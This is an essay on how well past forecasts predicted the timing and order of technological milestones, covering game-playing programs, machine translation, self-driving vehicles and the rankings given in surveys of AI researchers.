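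Funding explains much of this. The United States cut its space budget after the Apollo landings and cancelled its nuclear rocket programme in 1973, while cheaper uncrewed probes went ahead. Gordon and Helmer had asked the weapons panel for one set of dates with normal funding and another with a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, the panel expected a crash programme to at least halve the wait.

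But the budget can't be the whole explanation, because the space panel expected people to land on Mars and return before a small probe left the solar system, even though the probe was surely easier.

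## Game-playing programs: forecasts of which games would fall first

Forecasts about games are easier to score than forecasts about space travel because the rules of games don't change, the winner is rarely disputed, and a game-playing program costs far less than a nuclear rocket. Researchers also published explicit rankings of games. In 1990 Victor Allis, Jaap van den Herik and Bob Herschberg, who worked on game-playing programs in the Netherlands, forecast how well the best program would play each of 15 games in 2000. *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (Allis, 1994) reprints the forecasts and comments on them.

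They sorted the games into five levels. The highest was *solved*, meaning the result of perfect play by both sides is known. *Over champion* means clearly stronger than the best human, and *world champion* means about as strong. A *grandmaster* program beats most human players, and below that is *amateur*. In a review of solved games, van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck (2002) used the same levels to forecast how well programs would play a similar list of games in 2010.

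### Counting positions and counting games

Allis used two measures of a game's size. *State-space size* is the number of positions reachable from the start. *Game-tree size* is roughly the number of lines of play a program would have to follow to find the result by exhaustive search. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 positions, but its game tree has about 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 end points, because players can reach the same position by different orders of moves.

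For larger games, Allis estimated the size of the tree by raising the typical number of legal moves to the power of the typical game length. A chess player has about 35 legal moves, and a game lasts about 80 turns, counting each side's turn separately, which gives 35⁸⁰, or about 10¹²³. The figure for checkers is about 10³¹, because players must capture when they can, which leaves 2.8 legal moves on average. Go has about 250 moves a turn and 150 turns, which gives 10³⁶⁰. A well-organised search needs to examine only about the square root of these numbers, which for chess is still more than 10⁶⁰ positions.

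Allis also considered whether pieces leave the board during play, since a program can then store the result of every ending, and whether a game can end suddenly, as when someone gets five in a row. He considered how strong the existing programs were and how many people were working on them. The forecasters put Chinese chess a level below chess mainly because it had received less work.

The sizes in the table come from Hsu's lecture slides, *Two-Player Perfect Information Games* (2015), which also reprint both lists of forecasts.

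| Game | Positions | Game tree | Forecast for 2000 | Forecast for 2010 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qubic (3D tic-tac-toe) | 10³⁰ | 10³⁴ | Solved | – | Solved 1980 |
| Connect-four | 10¹⁴ | 10²¹ | Solved | – | Solved 1988 |
| Go-moku (five in a row) | 10¹⁰⁵ | 10⁷⁰ | Solved | – | Solved 1992 |
| Nine men's morris | 10¹⁰ | 10⁵⁰ | Solved | – | Solved 1993 |
| Awari | 10¹² | 10³² | Solved | Solved | Solved 2002 |
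| Renju | 10¹⁰⁵ | 10⁷⁰ | Over champion | – | Solved 2000 |
| Checkers | 10²¹ | 10³¹ | Over champion | Solved | Won man-machine title 1994; solved 2007 |
| Othello | 10²⁸ | 10⁵⁸ | Over champion | Solved | Beat champion 6–0 in 1997; solved 2023 |
| Scrabble | – | – | Over champion | Over champion | Ahead of the best players by about 2000 |
| Backgammon | – | – | Over champion | Over champion | About level with the champion in 1998 |
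| Chess | 10⁴⁶ | 10¹²³ | World champion | Over champion | Beat champion 1997 |
| Draughts (10 × 10 board) | 10³⁰ | 10⁵⁴ | World champion | Over champion | Lost to a former champion in 2012 |
| Chinese chess | 10⁴⁸ | 10¹⁵⁰ | Grandmaster | World champion | Professional 7-dan in 2007 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 10⁷¹ | 10²²⁶ | – | Grandmaster | Beat a reigning champion in 2017 |
| Bridge | – | – | Grandmaster | Grandmaster | Beat champions at part of the game in 2022 |
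| Go | 10¹⁷² | 10³⁶⁰ | Amateur | Amateur | Amateur 1-dan in 2010; beat Lee Sedol in 2016 |

### How the two lists turned out

By the end of 2000, only one pair of games, renju and awari, was clearly in the wrong order. Renju is a form of go-moku in which the first player may not make certain moves. The forecasters expected programs to play it better than any human, but Wágner and Virág went further and solved it in 2000. The forecasters also expected awari, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds, to be solved by then, but it wasn't.

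In 1994, Allis explained why the forecasts for renju and awari had missed. He called the renju forecast a compromise between two versions of the game. He expected the version without opening restrictions to be solved and the professional version to reach only grandmaster level. Solving awari needed about two terabytes of disk space, and nobody considered it urgent. Müller (2023) reports in *Solution Methods for Two Player Games* that 144 processors eventually computed the result of all 889 billion reachable positions.

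Several other programs, including those for backgammon and bridge, were weaker than forecast but did not fall below programs for games that the forecasters had ranked lower. With the usual rule for ties, the concordance across the 15 games is about 0.9. The level of draughts and Chinese chess programs in 2000 is debatable, but changing it by one level barely changes the concordance.

That score overstates the forecasters' skill, though, because they already knew a lot about the outcome. Connect-four was already solved in 1990, and so was qubic, although they didn't know it. Othello programs had played at about world-champion level since 1980. Ranking the games by how well programs already played them would probably have worked nearly as well.

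The second list is more impressive, at least for solving. Van den Herik and colleagues predicted that awari, checkers and Othello would be solved by 2010, and these were the next three games on their list that anyone solved. Awari was solved in 2002. *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) reported that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, after dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989. Othello was not solved until 2023. Most of the other forecasts for 2010 were about right, but the one for international draughts was too optimistic, since a former world champion, Alexander Schwarzman, won a match against one of the best programs in 2012.

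### Dates for chess and Go

Forecasts of when a program would beat the world chess champion became accurate once programs were strong. Simon and Newell forecast that it would take ten years, and it took forty. According to Allis, van den Herik forecast in 1983 that it would happen before 2000, and it happened in 1997. The 1990 list was also right about chess.

Progress in chess was fairly steady by then, because faster computers searched deeper and deeper search won more games. Levy (1997) reviewed the previous two decades of forecasts to see who had been nearly right and by what margin. He compared them with two simple extrapolations, one based on how many positions programs examined per second and the other on how much their playing strength improved each year. But even experts who knew about this progress could be too cautious. In 1994, when the best chess program ranked between 100th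 and 150th in the world, Allis thought it unclear whether the champion would lose to a program within a decade, and the champion lost three years later.

The date also depends on what counts as beating the champion. Levy concluded only that Deep Blue belonged in the top four with Kasparov, Karpov and Anand, not that it was the best player in the world. The question of when chess programs would become superhuman was still open in an editorial published five years later in the ICGA Journal, which covers computer games.

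Forecasters had good reasons to expect a long wait for Go. According to the Go software maker Smart Games, a prize of about US$1.6 million was available until 2000 for the first program to beat a top professional. Programs had to work their way up by playing local youth champions, typically about 12 years old, and never got past the stage with an eight-stone head start. In 2002 an article in the ICGA Journal explained that nobody could write a good evaluation function for Go, a formula that estimates who is winning, and said programs were unlikely to match strong players' reading of a position in the foreseeable future. After checkers fell, Roy Laird, chairman of the board of the American Go Association, called Go "the last refuge of human intelligence" in Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*.

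Forecasts that looked only a decade ahead did better. Allis thought in 1994 that even an amateur dan rating for Go programs by 2000 would exceed expectations, and the 2000 list predicted that they would still be at amateur level in 2010. Both were right. A 2004 editorial in the ICGA Journal also correctly predicted slow progress in several games until at least 2010, "and for Go even longer".

From about 2004, Go programs began to improve quickly by playing out thousands of random continuations and choosing the moves that won most often. By March 2012 a program called Zen could beat a top-ranked professional with a four-stone head start. Hsu's slides, dated 22 October 2015, record no major breakthrough since 2012. That month, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in a private match that DeepMind announced the following January. Hut's forecast of a hundred years and Levy's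 of 2035 were both far too late.

Chess fell before Go, in the order forecast by Good and in the 1990 list. Early forecasts for chess gave dates that were too soon because forecasters overestimated how fast search would improve, while forecasts for Go gave dates that were too late because forecasters assumed that search would remain the main method.

### Bridge

Bridge is the worst ordering mistake on both lists. Forecasters expected programs to reach grandmaster level by 2000 and then again by 2010, one level above Go both times. In 1994 Allis admitted that the forecast looked "somewhat optimistic", since the best bridge programs played at amateur level at best. According to Allis, David Levy claimed in 1989 that existing technology was enough to build a bridge program of world-champion strength by brute-force search. Levy expected Go to take until about 2035, so he wrongly placed bridge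 decades before Go.

In 2022, six years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the French company NukkAI's program NooK beat eight bridge champions in Paris. It played the cards but did not bid.

Bridge is hard for reasons that neither measure of size captures. A player sees only 13 of the 52 cards during the bidding and has to infer the rest from other people's bids, which may follow a system the program doesn't know. Allis thought programs could not gain experience as people do, and that this mattered most in bridge and Go. He expected humans to stay ahead at both for at least ten years.

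This diagnosis was more accurate than the ranking. Programs did need to learn, and once they could, Go fell. But if the lack of learning had been the only obstacle, bridge should have fallen at about the same time. Hidden cards can't fully explain bridge's delay, because Müller reports that researchers essentially solved a two-player form of poker in 2015. Bridge also requires a partner and a shared bidding language, and it has probably attracted much less money than Go.

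### Does size predict the order?

The number of positions in a game was a good guide to whether brute force could solve it. Allis estimated in 1994 that computers could fully enumerate games with up to about 10¹¹ positions, and awari was slightly over that limit. In *Solved Games (I)*, a talk about the 2002 review, Scheuring (2010) reports that van den Herik and colleagues expected the limit to rise to 10¹³. Hsu puts the limit at about that level from 2007.

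Size is a much worse guide to the order in which games were solved. Heule and Rothkrantz note in *Solving games* that qubic was the first of eight games to be solved, although it has more positions than most of the others, while awari was the last, although it is one of the smallest. If we predict that smaller games are solved first, the concordance for their eight games is 0.44 when size is measured by number of positions and 0.54 when it is measured by game tree, about what guessing would give. The figures rise to 0.69 and 0.76 if we add checkers, Othello and five games still unsolved when Müller surveyed the field in 2023 (draughts, chess, Chinese chess, shogi and Go). Size helps to separate games as different as connect-four and chess, but it is not much use for ordering the small games.

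Heule and Rothkrantz argue that how early a game is solved depends on whether a known technique can shorten the proof. In qubic a player can make one threat after another, leaving the opponent only one sensible reply, so the solution had to store a strategy for only 2,929 positions. No such shortcut existed for awari, and its solution covers all 889 billion positions. They show that games to which more techniques applied were generally solved earlier, but they rated the games after knowing the dates. They also forecast that checkers and Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, would probably be solved within the decade. Checkers was solved in 2007, but full-size Hex was still out of reach in 2013, when researchers solved a single opening on a 10 × 10 board.

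A game's size should predict when programs solve it better than it predicts when they beat people at it. Müller explains that a program can ignore most moves when playing, but to solve a game it has to refute every move the losing side could make. Beating the champion also depends on who the champion is. In checkers, the program Chinook lost its first title match to Marion Tinsley in 1992 and won the title in 1994 because illness led Tinsley to resign the rematch after six draws.

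The older record doesn't show this difference clearly. Programs beat or replaced the champion at checkers in 1994, at chess and Othello in 1997, at Go in 2016 and at shogi in 2017. Ranking these games by game-tree size puts eight of the nine untied pairs in the right order. Adding draughts, where programs trailed long after they had won at chess and Othello, lowers the score to nine of 12, or 0.75, about the same as for solving.

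Since 2016, however, the size of a game's tree has mattered much less for winning. AlphaGo first learned from human games and then improved by playing against itself. In 2017 its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules and, through self-play, overtook the strongest existing programs at chess, shogi and Go. It needed about four hours of training for chess and two for shogi, although shogi's game tree is about 10¹⁰³ times as large. The existing chess program may have been harder to beat. Self-play gave programs the evaluation function that nobody had been able to write for Go, so they could choose good moves without examining most of the tree.

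Machine learning has helped much less with solving games, partly because running a neural network at every position is slow. Hsu (2018), in a later version of the slides, uses the word loosely in calling Go "solved" because AlphaGo beat top players. By 2023 the largest board on which anyone had solved Go was 5 × 6, while the standard board is 19 × 19.

### From board games to open-ended tasks

Forecasters had a good measure of difficulty for board games because the rules describe the task completely. Allis could estimate the size of chess or Go without writing a program, and because most programs used the same kind of search, a game's size roughly indicated how much computation that search needed. Forecasters had no such count for games such as StarCraft and Angry Birds, which appeared in later surveys of AI researchers.

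Tasks such as running a hospital ward or advising a client on a contract are harder still to measure. They have no list of legal moves, and people may disagree for years about whether the job was done well. Self-play also depends on fixed rules, because the program has to know who won to learn from the game. The way Go suddenly became easy may therefore not carry over to these tasks, and the good record of the two rankings is weak evidence that anyone can rank such tasks.

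It is more useful to ask forecasters which method their ranking assumes. The 1990 list ranked games well by how hard they were for search, with bridge as the main exception, and it worked because search remained the dominant method throughout the period it covered. A forecaster who had ranked the games by how easily a program could generate and score its own practice games would have placed Go well ahead of bridge. There was little reason to rank them that way in 1990, although in 1994 Allis described a backgammon program that had taught itself in 1.5 million games and come within a point of beating a former world champion.

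## Machine translation and self-driving vehicles: dated promises and the order of arrival

Translation and driving are open-ended tasks, unlike chess and Go, but people promised dates for automating them, and machine translation and self-driving vehicles are now in everyday use. We can therefore check whether the dates were right, whether the stages within each field came in the expected order, and whether translation and driving were automated in the expected order relative to other tasks.

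### Three to five years

On 7 January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reports that the program had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 words, stems and endings. Most of its sixty or so sentences were about organic chemistry. For each Russian item the dictionary held up to two English equivalents and some numerical codes, which the rules used to choose an equivalent or change the word order. For example, the stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle", and one rule chose between them by checking the code of the ending that followed.

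Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" machines might well be translating several languages in important fields. In a front-page New York Times story, *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, Plumb (1954) reported that IBM would design a machine specially for translation that should be ready in three to five years.

Google moved its translation service to neural networks, programs that learn from examples, in late 2016. If good general translation arrived then, it took 62 years, at least 12 times as long as Dostert forecast. If translation in a narrow field counts, he was wrong by a factor of about five, because a Canadian system began translating weather forecasts from English into French in the late 1970s.

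Dostert and his colleague Paul Garvin also predicted the order of progress. They told Plumb that they had started with Russian because it was difficult, and that a system able to translate it could handle anything. German and French would come next, and other European languages could follow "at will".

Machine translation also looked closer than other tasks. Dostert's latest date for it was 1959, and Simon and Newell's date for a computer chess champion was 1967, but the chess champion came 19 years before machine translation.

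### The box in the pen

The best-known sceptic was Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist at the Hebrew University. In his survey *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) recalls that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation. Before the Georgetown demonstration, Bar-Hillel (1953) had written that accurate, fully automatic translation seemed out of the question in the near future.

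Bar-Hillel set out his main argument in an appendix to the survey, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In his example, Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." He assumed that *pen* can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Anyone who knows English picks the playpen, because a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. The text doesn't mention the sizes, and no dictionary or program of the time contained them.

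Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research, had suggested that a computer could work out a word's meaning by looking at enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, who already know a lot about the world. When his colleagues proposed giving the machine that knowledge, he answered that it would need "a universal encyclopedia", which he thought absurd. Even an encyclopedia wouldn't be enough, because people infer new facts all the time. Someone who knows there are eight chairs in a room also knows there are more than five and fewer than nine. Nobody had a serious plan for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

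Bar-Hillel didn't think sentences like the one about the pen were common, and he allowed that an article might contain none. But as long as they sometimes occurred, a person would have to check the machine's work. He also warned against the "80% fallacy", the belief that once a program has dealt with 80% of a problem, the rest will take only a little more work. He thought the rest would take many times the effort, and that a few per cent would always be out of reach.

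Bar-Hillel predicted an order of arrival and came close to saying that the last stage would never arrive. He expected commercial translation by a machine with a human editor fairly soon, but he considered good translation without an editor unattainable, and Bar-Hillel (1962) extended this judgment to scientific and technical texts. According to Time's *Translation Trouble*, he had no hope at all for literature, so technical prose was the more realistic goal.

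### The 1966 report

In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up a committee, usually called ALPAC, to advise the American agencies that were paying for this research. One of its members, Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, had already agreed with the main points of Bar-Hillel's critique (Oettinger, 1963). The committee's report, *Language and Machines* (National Academy of Sciences, 1966), found that the government had spent some $20 million on it in ten years. When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, it had to ask people to edit them, and the edited translations cost more than ordinary ones and took slightly longer to produce. In one test, readers of unedited machine translations of physics texts were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

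The committee printed some of the 1954 sentences beside four newer systems' translations of a Russian article about space biology. The 1954 output was easier to read, but the developers had chosen those sentences to suit the program, while the newer systems had to translate whatever the article contained.

Bar-Hillel's first stage was late too. The US Air Force paid $36 per thousand Russian words for machine translation with human editors, more than the $33 that contract translators charged. Computers worked better as a simpler aid at a translation agency of the West German armed forces, where they printed a list of the technical terms in each text with their German equivalents. Translators without such a list took 66% longer on average.

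The committee saw no "immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It said a breakthrough might come suddenly, but thought this very unlikely. It also doubted that machine translation was needed, since there were more translators than jobs. Although the committee recommended more research on computers and language, American funding for machine translation fell sharply afterwards. The forecast may therefore have caused some of the long wait.

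The report also quotes a forecast that gave an order but no date. Victor Yngve, who worked on translation at MIT, wrote that adequate translation would come only when machines could "understand" the text. He said nobody could tell how soon anyone would acquire the necessary knowledge.

### Did translation have to wait for understanding?

Google's 2016 system learned from a huge number of sentences paired with their translations. It had no encyclopedia and couldn't answer questions or write essays. It made mistakes that anyone with ordinary knowledge of the world would avoid, but hundreds of millions of people found it useful. Programs that could answer open-ended questions and write passable essays came into general use with ChatGPT in November 2022. If "adequate" means useful, adequate translation came six years before understanding, and Yngve had the order wrong.

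If "adequate" means as good as a professional, he did better. For *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) had people rate translations for 16 language pairs. The best system was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google. It was in the top group for 14 pairs, and for ten of those it equalled or beat the human translators. The translators were professionals, but their work had not necessarily had the extra editing that a published novel or a sworn translation gets. By this standard, machine translation became good at about the same time as general language ability, or slightly later.

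Bar-Hillel was probably right that first-rate translation needs knowledge of the world, but he was wrong to assume that people would have to compile that knowledge in an encyclopedia. Language models learn a great deal about toy boxes and playpens from ordinary text. Weaver's idea of using the surrounding words to work out a word's meaning looks much better than it did in 1960, now that programs are trained on enormous amounts of text.

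Work on translation also helped produce general language ability, whereas Yngve had expected understanding to come first and make translation possible. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in June 2017, and its main tests were translation from English into German and French.

Translation, question answering and essay writing became good within about six years of each other, roughly a tenth of the time since 1954. In the model described earlier, this is a field error, since one family of methods brought all three forward together. Their order was therefore hard to predict and of little use to know. Knowing that they would arrive together would have been more useful. RAND's science panel, which forecast translators for 1972, was wrong about the whole group.

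### Translation quality by language

Dostert and Garvin were wrong to think that other languages would follow easily once a program had mastered a hard one. Kocmi and colleagues' raters marked the errors in each translation and gave it a score from 0 to 100. Each row below compares the best system with the human translators. Scores in different rows aren't strictly comparable, because the raters and texts differed.

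| Languages | Best machine | Human translators |
|---|---|---|
| Czech to German | 90.7 | 82.8 |
| English to Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| English to Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| English to Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| English to Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 |

The amount of text available for training explains much of the pattern. The systems were well behind human translators in Icelandic, which has fewer than 400,000 speakers. For Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, they often wrote Swahili instead. But they did very well in Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal with relatively little written material, probably because it is close to Hindi.

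The human translation into Maasai scored under 10 too, so something may also have been wrong with the translation or the ratings. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that human raters agree much less about languages with few resources, so the scores for those languages are less certain.

*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), the latest large effort, presents systems from Meta that can translate from 1,600 languages and into about 1,200 with at least some success. They roughly doubled the number of languages that models understand well, from about 200 to over 400, out of some 7,000 in the world. Models often understand a rare language but cannot write it, so translation *from* a language usually becomes usable before translation *into* it. Small models specialised for translation matched or beat a general model with about nine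 times as many parameters or more. This is some evidence that good translation does not need a powerful general system, although the small models were themselves built on a general one.

Both Bar-Hillel and the 1966 committee thought that machines were better suited to scientific texts than to literature. In Kocmi and colleagues' test, literary texts got the highest scores and transcribed speech the lowest. This doesn't prove that machines can translate literature. The English literary text was an amateur story from a fan-fiction site, and the organisers chose the news, speech and social media texts for difficulty but not this story. Raters who count errors may also miss whether a translation keeps the author's voice.

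### Promised dates for driverless cars

In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Ford announced in August 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride-hailing service by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

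Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, keeps a list of twenty such predictions by senior executives. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that 18 of the dates had passed and none of the predictions had come true.

Brin was not far off. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, eight years after he spoke, which was at least 1.6 times as long as he had predicted. Ford shut down its self-driving venture in 2022. Brooks reports that in October 2025 Musk was promising 500 Tesla robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. By November the plan was to double a fleet that had started with 30. All these dates were too early, which is what a shared error about pace would produce.

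Surveys of experts have often asked when cars would reach each *level* of automation. At level 3 the car drives itself, but a person must take over when the car signals. At level 4 nobody needs to take over, within a set area and suitable weather, and level 5 has no such limits. Waymo's level 4 taxis opened to the public in Phoenix five months before Honda leased out the first 100 level 3 cars in Japan. The levels describe what the person in the car has to do, so a company can skip one, as Waymo did with level 3.

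### Brooks's earliest dates

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published his own forecasts for self-driving cars, robots and AI, and space travel, and promised to score them every January until 2050. In the first scorecard (Brooks, 2019), "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2031" means by that year, and "NIML", for "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050. Of the 18 forecasts in the driving table, 14 give only an earliest year, three are NIML, and one gives both an earliest and a latest year.

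An earliest date is much easier to get right than a median forecast. Brooks said that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. The share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so he counts the forecast as correct. He also calls it "probably wildly optimistic", but his scoring has no penalty for that. Someone who answered "no earlier than 2100" to every question would have a nearly perfect record. Brooks deserves credit for going against the optimism of 2018 and for committing to so many years of public scoring. But his record is mostly evidence that he was right to doubt the executives' dates, and much weaker evidence about whether he could have given better ones.

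His earliest dates also imply a rough order. Six of them concern driverless taxis and special motorway lanes.

| Milestone | No earlier than | Arrival, if remote help is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | Not reached |
| Taxi service with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | 2020 |
| Reserved lane with closely spaced, communicating cars | 2024 | Not reached |
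| Taxis in ten big US cities, using cars that people also drive | 2025 | Not reached |
| The same in 50 cities | 2028 | Not reached |
| Taxi service with free choice of stops in part of a city | 2032 | 2024 |

Brooks put 4.5 of the nine comparable pairs of milestones in the right order, counting a tie as half, so his concordance is 0.5. The 2019 scorecard lists 2022 for the first taxi service, and using that date would lower his concordance to 0.44. All four pairs he got wrong involve the last milestone, a taxi that goes where the passenger wants. Without that milestone, his concordance would be 0.88.

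Brooks might object that nothing in the table has arrived, since Waymo's cars can ask people for help and so aren't truly driverless. If so, no pair can be scored yet, and no milestone has arrived before the earliest date he gave for it. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like the last milestone, eight years earlier than he had forecast, but that it wasn't what people had been expecting. He calls such cases "hemming and hawing". The service does differ from what was promised, but passengers in San Francisco can get a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat, and a forecast that doesn't count this is of little use to a taxi driver.

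Brooks did better at predicting the order in which driving and other tasks would arrive. He expected conversational programs that keep track of long exchanges to be in use by about 2025, well before driverless taxis that go where the passenger wants. Chatbots that roughly fit that description spread in 2023, a year before Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 also expected language to come first, with translation in 2024 and truck driving in 2027.

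### Which kind of driving came first

Many people expected self-driving vehicles to work on motorways before city streets, because motorways have no pedestrians or crossings. Brooks's first milestone was a reserved motorway lane where drivers could let go of the wheel. Lorries spend most of their time on motorways, and removing the driver saves a company a wage. Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, recalls public fears around 2018 that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear. Opinion was divided about private cars. Brooks says the original idea was a family car that needed no driver, while Ford's 2016 plan was for taxis.

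| Forecast order | What happened in driverless service |
|---|---|
| Motorways before city streets | City taxis from 2020. Waymo offered motorway rides in 2025 and withdrew them in May 2026 |
| Lorries before taxis | Taxis from 2020. A handful of lorries from 2025 |
| Private cars before taxis | Taxis from 2020. No private cars yet |

The first two orders were wrong, and so was the third for anyone who shared the original idea. The forecasters were thinking about how hard the driving was, but what happens when the car gets stuck also matters. A taxi company chooses which streets its cars use and keeps staff to help them. Brooks describes remote workers who tell a stuck Waymo what to do, and gig workers who earn about $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic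 lights, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that the staff couldn't keep up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. The owner of a private car has no such staff. Stopping on a city street causes a traffic jam, but stopping on a motorway can kill people, and a heavy lorry takes longer to stop than a car. Since much the same explanation covers all three mistakes, they amount to roughly one piece of evidence about forecasters' judgment.

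If the milestone is a car that drives while a person supervises, the forecasts look much better. Private cars with this feature came before driverless taxis, and the systems worked on motorways years before they could handle city streets.

The number of driverless vehicles is still small. Brooks quotes an estimate for August 2025 of about 1,800 Waymo cars in five US cities, with 800 in San Francisco, 500 in Los Angeles, 400 in Phoenix, 100 in Austin and 36 in Atlanta. Amazon's Zoox carries some passengers in Las Vegas and San Francisco. In the most recent account, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, Brooks expects Waymo to reach its target of ten cities by the end of the year, but not to reach five times that number in 2027. He says Tesla's robotaxis all still have a person inside or in a car close behind. In China, Baidu runs driverless taxis in several cities.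 Lorries are much further behind. In spring 2025 the American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel, but within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the lorry manufacturer's request.

Judgments of driverless taxis have also depended on when people made them. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (January 2024) said events had vindicated the sceptics, because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. General Motors closed its robotaxi company, Cruise, that December. By then Waymo was carrying paying passengers all over San Francisco.

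### When feasible and deployed give different orders

Self-driving cars were demonstrated on motorways before city streets, as people expected. In 1995 a car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a journey from Pittsburgh to San Diego, mostly on motorways, while the people inside worked the pedals. City driving followed 12 years later, in 2007, when six vehicles finished a race that the US defence research agency DARPA held on the streets of a disused air base. Neither demonstration meets the full definition of *feasible*, but they are the closest we have to dates for it. Driverless taxi service came in the opposite order, reaching city streets five years before motorways.

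The same reversal happens between fields. In October 2015 a Google car took a blind man through Austin with nobody else on board, about a year before Google's translation service switched to neural networks. Driving came first if a demonstration counts as arrival, but translation was far ahead in ordinary use, because Google could improve it for everyone with one software change and a bad translation usually does little harm. A self-driving taxi company, by contrast, needs cars, depots, staff and permits in every new city. Brooks thinks many bad forecasts come from confusing the speed of research with the speed of deployment, and here that confusion would have reversed the order.

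## Surveys of AI researchers: agreement about order, disagreement about dates

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asks researchers when machines will be able to do each of a long list of tasks. AI Impacts, a research group, has run it three times with academic collaborators and kept most of the questions the same. We can therefore see whether researchers who disagree about dates still agree about the order, and how much the order changed between surveys.

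### Who answered, and what they answered

A 2016 survey went to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the answers of 352 researchers. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) went to a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences. The 2023 survey added four publication venues and paid participants $50.

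| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Narrow tasks | 32 | 32 | 39 |
| Even chance that machines outperform people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines can take over every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The narrow tasks include folding laundry, playing Angry Birds better than any human and writing a bestselling novel. The seven the organisers added in 2023 include wiring a house and solving a famous open problem in mathematics. All the questions are about when something becomes feasible, in the sense defined earlier, not when it will be in ordinary use.

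Each respondent was asked about only four of the narrow tasks, chosen at random, so the order of the tasks comes from comparing different people's answers. Most tasks had between 24 and 52 respondents in 2016 and about 250 in 2023. With so few people per task in 2016, a handful of optimists could move a task several places. The questions about occupations instead asked the same people to date the automation of four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, and then date the automation of all jobs.

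### How far the dates move

The 2023 respondents put machines that outperform people at every task twice as far away when the question asked for probabilities instead of years. The wording also mattered in 2016. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that the median respondent expected an even chance after 40 years, but people asked for the chance within 40 years said 30%. For the 32 narrow tasks, Grace (2017) reports that the median respondent gave at least an even chance of arrival within ten years to 16 under one form of the question and 28 under the other.

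Asking about jobs instead of tasks makes an even bigger difference. In 2023 the forecast for all occupations was about 70 years later than the forecast for all tasks, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Thinking about particular jobs first may have made people more cautious. Another possible reason is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People may also have thought about physical work, or about whether employers would adopt the machines, only when the question mentioned jobs.

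This is a mistake in order as well as a disagreement about dates, and we can spot it before we know the outcome. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every task in every job, so the date for all jobs can't be later than the date for all tasks. All three surveys put it more than sixty years later. In 2023 the combined forecasts even put the automation of surgeons and AI researchers after the date when machines would outperform people at everything.

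The dates also change unevenly over time. The forecast for all tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. *Forecasting AI Progress*, the 2019 survey mentioned at the start, reports that its organisers contacted all 352 respondents from 2016 and could match the answers of 49 to their earlier ones. Over those three years, this group's combined date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group is so small that this could be chance.

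The 296 new respondents in that survey gave 2060 as the date for machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical paid worker. This is a lower bar than doing *every* task better. AI Impacts warns that much of the data isn't comparable with the other surveys because the 2019 team reworded so many questions.

### Jobs: nearly the same order everywhere

In a 2016 survey, AI researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a median forecast of 30 years until machines would outperform people at every task, while those who had taken theirs in North America gave a median of 74 years. The two groups also gave different dates for when machines would outperform people at particular jobs, but they put the jobs in nearly the same order.

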